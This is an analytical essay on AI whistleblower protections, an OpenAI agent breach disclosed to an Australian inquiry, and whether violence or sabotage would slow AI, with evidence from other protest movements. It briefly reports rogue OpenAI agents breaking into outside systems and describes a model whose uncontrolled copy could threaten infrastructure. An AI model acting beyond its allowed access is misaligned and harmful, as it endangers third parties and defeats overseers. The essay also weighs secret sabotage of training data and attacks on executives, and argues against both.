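Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach for up to 54 days. A whistleblower could not have shortened that period, since people can only report what they know. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It has since notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

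During the next 29 days, by contrast, some employees knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said it had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. An insider could have ended this part of the delay with one phone call, but would have risked their job over an incident that OpenAI was about to disclose anyway.

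Officials may keep a whistleblower's report secret for some time, especially if the incident embarrasses them too. On 18 September the security chief of the agency that runs Medicare wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The public heard about the breach from the prime minister later that month.

In response to the disclosure, Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A duty to report is more dependable than a whistleblower because it doesn't require anyone to risk their career. But a company might ignore the duty, and insiders would then be the people most likely to reveal that.

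### What the law protects

California, the European Union and the US Senate have each tried to protect AI whistleblowers in different ways. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also runs a channel for whistleblower reports.

| | California SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Office channel | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
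| Who is covered | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address critical safety risks | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | People with a professional connection to a model's provider | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers qualify | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could expose advanced AI to theft, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
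| Where reports go | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | An internal channel or public authorities, and the public in some cases | The AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company who can act |
| Remedies | A court order and legal fees | National remedies, with the burden of proof on the employer | None of its own | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
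| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Open since November 2025 | A bill, not yet law |

Of the four, only SB 53 is both written for frontier developers and in force in the state where most of them are based. Its protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An engineer with a job like Coxon's, working on training without safety duties, is probably not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. "Illusion" overstates this a little, because the law forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports and requires large developers to offer those employees an anonymous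 internal channel with monthly updates. An older Californian law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency.

By the end of November, Congress had not passed a statute overriding SB 53 or other state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Federal opposition may still discourage other states. Utah's HB 286 would have let AI whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

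The European directive covers far more people and is the only one of these laws that can protect someone who goes public. Whistleblowers must usually have tried an official channel first and waited up to three months for a response, or up to six in some cases, but they can go public at once if there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law. This matters less than it would in America, because the AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce serious risks, so a European who reports that a company ignored such a risk is usually reporting a breach of the law too.

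An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office an encrypted, anonymous report, and the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent it. But if the employer finds out and fires the engineer, a European directive is unlikely to help in a California court.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill, comes closest to protecting employees who report dangers that break no law. It would count a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger as a violation in itself. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. They would not have to prove that anyone broke a law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

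Under the bill, a whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. The burden of proof is taken from an aviation law. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule could decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive.

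The bill would have helped Kokotajlo only in part. No contract could waive the rights it creates, so OpenAI could not have used his shares to stop him from warning Congress. But the bill does not protect disclosures to the press, and OpenAI could still have asked him not to criticise it in public. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who broke into a colleague's files to get evidence would have no claim. The phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" may not include foreign agencies, so someone who told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in August might have had to argue in court that it does.

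Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate voted in July not to start debating the defence bill, over a dispute about Iran and military spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Unless Congress passes Grassley's bill before the session ends in early January, he will have to introduce it again.

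### How other industries' whistleblowers have fared

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, and just over half of the tips came from employees.

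Both samples contain only frauds that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many stayed hidden. Fraud also differs from dangerous research because it's illegal and leaves false accounts for an investigator to find. Insiders at AI companies will probably find it harder than fraud whistleblowers do to get officials to act on what they report. But outsiders know even less about an unreleased model than about a company's accounts, so the insiders' information may be worth more.

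Whistleblowers often suffer retaliation at work. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and his colleagues could identify the employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Ordinary complaints seem to be safer. In a 2013 survey of 6,420 American private-sector workers by the Ethics Resource Center, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The same organisation, since renamed, put the American figure at 79% in 2020. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in seven years, so different questions probably explain some of the increase, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk at any one company.

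AI researchers have an advantage over most employees because rivals want to hire them. But they may also have more to lose, since much of their wealth is often in shares of the company they would be accusing, and a warning that people believed could reduce the value of those shares.

### Would rewards or anonymous channels help?

Money seems to encourage reports. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Health care companies bill the government constantly, so their employees can often use this law. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. That gap is large, though the industries also differ in other ways.

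The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2011. Some of the tips it receives are worthless. It got about 25,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

Grassley's bill offers no rewards, and the SEC's formula would not work well for AI dangers. It pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, and a company pays no penalty for a danger that is legal. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $600 million, and 10% of that would be $60 million, but the act doesn't promise whistleblowers a share.

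A fund that replaced whistleblowers' lost company shares and paid their legal fees would suit AI better than giving them a percentage of fines. It could compensate someone who gave a careful warning about a danger that broke no law, and nobody would get rich by exaggerating. An independent panel would have to decide which warnings were careful, which is difficult but not obviously harder than the decisions employment courts already make.

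Anonymous reporting channels are worth having, though they protect people less than they appear to. If 12 employees saw a test result, a report about it has 12 suspects, and a company that logs access to documents can narrow the list further. Anonymity protects people better when many employees know about the danger.

Companies may benefit from internal reports too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than 1.2 million reports from American public companies and found that firms whose staff used reporting systems more faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because well-run firms get both more reports and fewer lawsuits, but the result at least contradicts the idea that many complaints are a sign of a bad company.

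### Dangerous leaks, honest mistakes and officials who do nothing

Some disclosures could do more harm than the conduct they expose. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain useful instructions, and details of a new training method would help rivals move faster. Employees can avoid most of this harm by choosing carefully what to send and to whom. A regulator needs to know that a model failed a test and that managers overruled the safety team, but not how to make the pathogen. Leaks of the dangerous material itself also face the unilateralist's curse, because any one of many insiders can publish it and only one has to misjudge the risk.

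That is a good argument for official channels, but not for making them the only ones. An agency may lack the staff to understand a report, or prefer not to publish it. The European rule, which lets an insider go public after giving officials a few months to respond, seems a reasonable compromise for most dangers. But three months is a long time in AI development, so the exception for imminent danger would have to cover a model that a company plans to release next week.

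Insiders can also be wrong. A researcher may see one bad result and not know that another team has already fixed the cause, or may think a warning was suppressed when colleagues had considered it and disagreed. Coxon's fear about the end of 2027 could be mistaken. Whistleblower laws protect people who had reasonable grounds for their concerns, even if they were wrong, since few would come forward if an honest mistake could ruin them. A false alarm wastes investigators' time and may damage a company's reputation, but the company can answer it with evidence.

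Nobody has to act on a disclosure. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, but Anthropic continued to train models. Australia learned about the breach, but its government has little say in how OpenAI trains models in California. Still, stronger routes such as regulation and treaties depend on information from insiders. A regulator can't enforce a safety framework without knowing that a company has ignored it, and MIRI's draft treaty relies on insiders to expose secret projects.

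An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous might secretly corrupt its training data instead of reporting the danger. Nobody can correct him if he has misjudged the danger, because nobody knows what he did. If he is right, his employer learns nothing about the danger and will probably blame a technical fault and train the model again. If he had reported the danger, his colleagues could have checked his evidence and stopped the run themselves.

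Sabotage could also make later disclosures harder. A company that finds a saboteur has good reason to restrict access to its models and watch its staff more closely. Fewer employees would then see the evidence a whistleblower needs, and those who did would find it harder to report anonymously.

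## Would violence or sabotage slow AI?

As far as anyone knows, violence and threats have not delayed any AI model. The three best-known incidents, one in 2025 and two in April 2026, injured nobody, and only two had to do with fear of advanced AI.

### The threats and attacks so far

Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025. Fellow campaigners said he had indicated beforehand that he might turn to violence against OpenAI, despite the group's policy of nonviolence. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices, and another campaigner called AI companies to warn their security teams. No attack followed. The public evidence comes mostly from other campaigners, no court has tested it, and no prosecution over the threat is publicly known.

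On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put out the flames, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors say he was carrying writings that called AI a danger to humanity and threatened executives at several companies.

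California charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law.

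Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender blamed a mental health crisis and denied that he had wanted to hurt anyone, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not then asking for it. A preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was due on 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No verdict has been reported in either case.

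Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The third incident took place four days before the attack on Altman's home. At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired at least a dozen shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and the attacker left a note opposing data centres. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’* reports that the police called the shooting targeted but named no suspect and gave no motive. No arrest has been reported since.

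If the note is genuine, the shooting was part of the local fight over data centres. Residents had protested against the project for months, partly because industry had already polluted the neighbourhood, and nothing made public connects the attack with superintelligence. The attack also had no visible effect. The city's development commission had approved the rezoning on 1 April. WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* reports that Gibson went to a council meeting on the evening after the shooting, and Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) reports that he said the shooting would not deter him.

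### Why attacks would fail even on their own terms

Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) that unlawful violence can't prevent extinction, however certain someone is that it is coming. He was responding, after the attack on Altman's home, to people who don't believe in the danger and sometimes say that anyone who did would resort to violence. Most of his answer is practical. Violence wouldn't help, just as a parent whose child has cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, whether the diagnosis is 50% or 99.9% certain.

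His first reason is that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere. If a product endangers only its willing customers, he would leave the decision to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, he would let cities or countries regulate it. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so it needs a treaty. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers could build it there, so driving an AI company out of a city doesn't protect even the people who live in that city.

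Yudkowsky also argues that people and companies are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would join other companies, and those companies would buy the chips Google no longer wanted. No researcher's ideas are irreplaceable either, since someone else would find them a few months later.

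The rankings of AI models support him. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. The company leading this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If the leading company had vanished, a rival would usually have matched its best model within about that time.

Seven weeks is only a rough guide to the delay. The index mostly covers released models, and a company may be further ahead with one it hasn't released. Rivals also learn from the leader, so they might have been slower without the leader's work to learn from, though they could have hired its staff.

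MIRI estimates that even closing the whole American AI industry would delay AI development by only about six months, and no saboteur could do nearly that much.

Yudkowsky's last reason is that a small delay would not prevent the outcome. Stopping one coal-fired power station prevents a little warming. But stopping 5% of AI research, he writes, would not prevent 5% of the deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would also be less than 5%, because many researchers work in parallel and the others would carry on.

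He compares the problem to nuclear weapons. People who feared in 1945 that every country would get the bomb spent years building a coalition for international controls. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines, and doing so would have left governments with the same reasons to build a bomb. The comparison is apt, though the controls were incomplete.

### Has the predicted backlash happened?

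An attack could make lawful limits on AI harder to get. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes this point briefly, and *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, written before the April attacks, lists many likely consequences. Five of them can be compared with what happened after the attacks. One is securitisation, in which an issue moves from open political debate to security agencies and emergency powers.

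| Predicted effect | What followed April 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit: people dismiss warnings about AI as extremism | Members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Amodei called for slower development | Whether support would have been greater without the attacks |
| Securitisation | A federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism, but legislators and voters still debated AI policy openly | Whether the attacks influenced any classified decision |
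| Secrecy inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn | Whether managers now distrust employees who raise concerns |
| Lost access to officials | Ten House members from both parties asked for faster action on AI oversight bills | Whether officials quietly refused to meet campaigners |
| Damage to US–China cooperation | The two governments agreed in May to hold talks and set up a dialogue in September | Whether either government took any notice of the attacks |

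None of the five has clearly happened. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* went too far in predicting that a single violent act would probably permanently brand the whole movement as extremist. Critics quickly blamed the movement for the attack on Altman's home, but by November a permanent ban on superintelligence had more political support than in April.

This is weak evidence that violence is harmless to the cause, because the attacks hurt nobody and other events soon overshadowed them. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents alarmed officials far more, and the support that campaigners gained in the summer would make any loss in April hard to detect. People would find it much harder to forget a murder or a series of attacks by an organised group.

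The least convincing prediction was that Beijing would refuse to deal with a movement associated with violence because it does not tolerate violence by private groups. The talks are between governments, and Beijing has no reason to blame American diplomats for a crime against an American executive. Attacks inside China, or attacks that appeared to have foreign support, could do much more damage.

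A sixth prediction was that frightened executives would speed up to reach safety through technological superiority. Nothing public suggests that the attack made OpenAI go faster or slower. After the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy, and wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. OpenAI's pauses later that year followed its own security failures.

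### The best objections

Some people who oppose violence still think these arguments claim too much. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished "violence doesn't help at all" from "violence helps less than peaceful methods". The first claim is easier to refute, so an essay that relies on it may fail to persuade the people most tempted by violence.

Delay has some value, as Grace and Amodei have both argued. Yudkowsky's own organisation wants a treaty to gain time. His claim that everyone would just die a little later is therefore true only if nobody uses the extra time well.

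The better reply is to compare the time an attack might gain with the time it might lose. Suppose, generously, that an attack is certain to gain seven weeks. A treaty that held for 20 years would gain about 1,040 weeks, so the attack would lose time on average if it lowered the chance of such a treaty by more than 7 ÷ 1,040, or about 0.7 percentage points. For a law that gained one year, the figure is 7 ÷ 52, or about 13 points. Both figures would be far lower for a realistic attack, which would probably gain nothing, as in April. The comparison also excludes any deaths the attack might cause.

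Nobody can measure changes that small in the chance of a treaty, and events since April don't show a large fall. If a treaty is already impossible, an attack can't make one less likely. But without a treaty or some other lasting limit, a seven-week delay would help only if researchers happened to solve the safety problem in that time.

Another objection is that the usual arguments are about attacks on people, although AI also depends on equipment. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why the paper assumed that attackers would choose researchers over infrastructure. Specialised equipment takes longer to replace than an executive, so this objection is stronger than the first.

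Lawful campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects, but there is no sign that they have delayed a frontier model, which suggests that the industry can absorb losses well. Data centres also serve hospitals and emergency services, so damaging them could kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

Sabotaging infrastructure would also make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors need advanced chips to be in a few known places. Owners who feared attacks would have a reason to disperse their equipment and hide its location, and governments would probably help them. Sabotage that briefly interrupted AI development could therefore make a longer pause harder to enforce.

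Secret sabotage inside a company would avoid the backlash only as long as the company didn't discover it. It would also waste most of the delay, because legislators can't use an extra month to pass a law if they don't know they have it, and safety researchers wouldn't change their plans either.

The same commenter thought that a violent group would probably split from the mainstream, as radical environmentalists have done, and that the mainstream would suffer little. The commenter added that small groups often have advantages against powerful states. A small group may avoid arrest for years, but stopping an industry spread over several continents is much harder.

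Separation is more plausible, and events since April fit it fairly well. But mainstream groups can't control who gets associated with them. Moreno-Gama had no role in PauseAI, but he had joined its Discord chat forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. Within days of the attack, PauseAI had to explain this to reporters. It said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that one had been flagged as ambiguous. An organised faction with former members of peaceful groups would bring far more questions, and probably police investigations of those groups. In Kirchner's case, other campaigners raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, which is a better way to keep a distance.

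The published arguments against violence have had less hostile scrutiny than their confident tone suggests. As another commenter noted, people who support terrorism are unlikely to correct an argument against it in public. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* also acknowledges leaving out the best case for violence because someone might quote it out of context, which is an understandable concern.

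### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Critics of the AI safety movement say its warnings make attacks more likely. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has long argued that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise people. Some critics go further and call criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown listener likely even if the speaker never asks for it. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, published earlier that week, may have contributed to the attack.

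The critics have a point about causes, because if prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama's writings, fear of AI shaped his choice of victim. The defence's account of psychosis doesn't contradict this, since a seriously ill person can still take his ideas from the news. But nobody can tell from one case whether he would have attacked someone else, or nobody, if he had never heard that AI could cause extinction.

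Leaders of the movement have condemned violence. After the attack, Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, but he thinks it is unreasonable to ask much more of the leaders. Any movement with enough followers will include some mentally ill people, and no leader can control them all. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, while there are very few known cases of threats or violence over AI risk.

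His main reply is that speech about a serious danger can't depend on what an unstable listener might do, because then one disturbed person could silence everybody else on any subject that upset him. He thinks that silence would be especially harmful when the subject is AI. By his account, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, and he argues that a misused or uncontrolled copy could have brought down the American power grid.

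He also accuses some critics of reasoning backwards when they conclude that belief in extinction must be wrong because it could be used to justify violence. Whether superintelligence would kill people depends on how such systems behave, not on what someone might conclude from the answer.

Yudkowsky is right that the possibility of a violent listener is a poor reason to suppress a warning, but speakers are still responsible for how they give it. A campaigner can say that a technology may kill everyone, and that only law can stop it, without calling its developers murderers. Calling them murderers mostly gives frightened listeners someone to hate instead of a lawful remedy to support.

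Opponents of the movement have responsibilities too. Yudkowsky complains that some of them falsely quote him as calling for the bombing of data centres, when he had written about states enforcing a treaty. Anyone who believes this may think a prominent campaigner approves of private attacks. He also says that some supporters of faster AI development have taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent, and that others on the same side objected.

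Online taunts that encourage campaigners to use violence show at most what a few people believe, and some of those people may only want to accuse their opponents of hypocrisy. Yudkowsky tells young campaigners that the taunts prove violence would help the other side, whose supporters would otherwise be afraid to encourage it. The taunts don't prove that, but his advice to ignore them is good.

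## What do studies of other movements show about violent and nonviolent tactics?

There have been too few attacks over AI to measure their effect on the cause, so the best evidence about tactics comes from other movements. Nonviolent movements have mostly done better than violent ones, but researchers define success in very different ways. Some count the fall of a government, and others count policy concessions, votes, or how sympathetic survey respondents feel after reading about a protest.

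### Campaigns against governments

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all tried to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

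The difference was larger when governments responded with force. The odds of full success were then more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones, and the odds of winning limited concessions were about twelve times as high. These multiples are estimates from a statistical model, and ratios of odds look bigger than the difference between two percentages.

Stephan and Chenoweth give two main explanations. More people will join a campaign that doesn't ask them to fight, and a government that shoots unarmed people loses support at home and abroad. They also expected soldiers and police to desert more often when they faced unarmed crowds. Desertions made success much more likely, but nonviolent campaigns did not cause significantly more of them.

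Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found that armed groups fighting at the same time did not improve a campaign's chances overall. The armed groups may have hurt campaigns indirectly by reducing participation. The study tested for a radical flank effect, which is the effect, good or bad, of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. Some people think this effect can be good because a violent group can make a peaceful group's demands look moderate. The evidence was mixed in two successful campaigns, in the Philippines in the 1980s and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994. Chenoweth and Schock concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent groups and seldom owe their success to them.

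The evidence on riots is less clear. Chenoweth (2023), in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, reviewed the research and found that organised armed violence seems to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, are more ambiguous. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for?*, studied 138 countries from 1991 to 2018 and found that waves of riots made governments more likely to give in. They think repeated riots exhaust a government's resources and will. An earlier study by Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley linked riots to political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries.

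These results contradict the claim that any violence ruins a movement. But they concern waves of riots, which need large crowds that keep coming back, so they don't support a lone attack.

### Do terrorist groups get what they want?

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. By his count, they had achieved three of their 42 stated policy aims, or 7%. In the three successes, as listed by the Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah drove first international peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won partial control of some areas of Sri Lanka.

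Both groups mostly attacked military targets. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed. Abrahms thinks this is because people infer a group's aims from its methods, so a government whose civilians are attacked concludes that the group wants to destroy its society and sees no point in making concessions. Abrahms (2012) later compared campaigns against civilians with guerrilla campaigns against armies, and found that attacks on civilians were less effective even when the groups had similar aims and strength.

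The 7% figure is probably too low for terrorism in general. A reader of nablatheta's *Terrorism is bad actually*, an essay against violence over AI, objected that people stop calling a group terrorist once it wins. The State Department's list also leaves out groups that disbanded before it began, such as the Irgun, whose bombings helped persuade Britain to leave Palestine in 1948. Adding ten missing successful aims to the sample, for example, would raise the rate to 13 out of 52, or 25%. But the list also omits many tiny groups that achieved nothing, and including them would lower the rate.

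Jakana Thomas found in 2014 that African governments in civil wars were more likely to negotiate with and make concessions to rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks. Those groups could offer an end to the war in return, while a person who attacks an AI executive has nothing similar to offer.

### Votes

Omar Wasow's 2020 paper, *Agenda Seeding*, covers Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, a case closer to that of campaigners who need support from American legislators. The Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. Richard Nixon won the national vote that year by less than one point, and Wasow thinks the violence decided the election.

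Wasow thinks news coverage explains much of the difference. Nonviolent protests led to stories about civil rights, especially when police attacked the protesters, while riots led to stories about crime and disorder. He told The New Yorker (*How Violent Protests Change Politics*, 2020) that nonviolent protest achieved many of the militants' aims without dividing the Democratic coalition.

The finding about violent protests is better supported than the one about nonviolent protests. Many of the riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, and rain kept some people at home. Rain is close to random, so Wasow could compare rainy places with dry ones to estimate how the riots affected the vote. He had no such method for nonviolent protests, which may have happened where people were already becoming more sympathetic.

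Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, rates Wasow's evidence as medium quality on violence and low quality on nonviolence. Dickens found better evidence that peaceful protests work. Where it rained on the conservative Tea Party protests of April 2009, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections was about one point lower. Rain on the protest date predicted the result better than rain on almost all of 627 other dates. Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in some settings. He had donated to PauseAI's American organisation and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

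The rain method can give misleading results. When other researchers applied it to the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain from a month before the protests seemed to affect the election almost as much as rain during them, and Dickens excluded the result.

Violence has also been followed by gains on particular policies. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on school funding before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that support for spending had risen among both Black and white voters. R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires* cites research on the 2020 protests that suggests riots can help under narrow conditions. In fairly liberal areas, conservatives were more supportive of the movement's policies if local protests had included some violence. But the institute warns that property damage lets officials talk about the protesters' behaviour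 instead of their grievance.

### Sympathy in experiments

Experiments can isolate the effect of a tactic because researchers randomly assign people to read about different protests. A 2021 meta-analysis by Nima Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The figures usually quoted from it are a gain of 0.25 for nonviolence and a loss of 0.04 for violence.

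A gain of 0.25 is small but clear. It means that someone who has read about a nonviolent protest will be more supportive than someone in the comparison group about 57% of the time. The estimate for violence is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.12. The meta-analysis therefore shows that nonviolent protest increases support, but it doesn't show that violence reduces it. Few of the experiments had a control group that read about neither tactic, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Roadblocks and peaceful occupations counted as nonviolent, so the benefit isn't limited to less disruptive protests such as marches.

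People may excuse violence that looks like a last resort. *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, reports three experiments on imaginary movements in Bhutan and Britain, with almost 1,400 participants. People were more willing to support a violent movement if it had first tried nonviolence and failed. This is worrying for campaigners who want to prevent violence, because the peaceful campaign for an AI treaty has not succeeded so far.

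Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran experiments on the radical flank effect. In a 2018 experiment with 800 people, violence by anti-racist protesters made them seem less reasonable and increased support for the white nationalists they opposed. In 2022 they ran two experiments with 2,772 people, on the animal rights and climate movements. Radical tactics by one group, such as property destruction, increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

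The two results are compatible because one experiment measured support for the violent group and the other two measured support for a moderate group in the same movement. A survey found a similar effect during a real protest, although a nonviolent one. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% during Just Stop Oil's blockade of a British motorway in November 2022.

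Simpson and his colleagues provide the best evidence that a radical wing can help, but the benefit depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Their participants read short descriptions of two separate factions. A voter who hears about an arson on the news may not know the difference between one AI safety group and another, and opponents have a reason to treat the groups as one. The experiments also don't show how a police investigation after a real attack would affect the movement.

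### How much would the criticisms change?

Several criticisms apply to the comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns, and some of them would weaken it considerably.

- **Nonviolent campaigns with violent wings.** Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as nonviolent if it was mainly so, and they admit that this simplifies movements such as the African National Congress, which used both methods. Many campaigns in the nonviolent group included riots. The conclusion should therefore be that mostly nonviolent mass movements do better than armed ones, rather than that complete nonviolence is necessary. Alexei Anisin is among those who have questioned the dataset, and even a reply that defends the field, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accepts that it has neglected several factors.
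- **Missing failures.** A nonviolent campaign that the police crush in its first week may never get into a history book. If researchers missed slightly more than one failed nonviolent campaign for each one they counted, the true success rate would be 26%, the same as for violence. But the main source for violent campaigns was a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so small armed groups that failed are missing too. Nobody knows which omission is larger.
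- **Violence as a sign of weakness.** People may turn to violence when their cause is already losing. Suppose that tactics make no difference, easy causes win 60% of the time and hard ones win 20%. To produce the observed success rates, about 83% of nonviolent campaigns and only 15% of violent ones would need to have easy causes. That is a very large difference, so this probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.
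- **Publication bias.** Few academics want to publish a paper that recommends riots. If unpublished experiments found that violence helps, the estimate of −0.04 could become slightly positive, and the gain from nonviolence could shrink. This is less of a problem for the 2008 comparison, because most political scientists then thought violence worked better, and a result in its favour would have been easy to publish.
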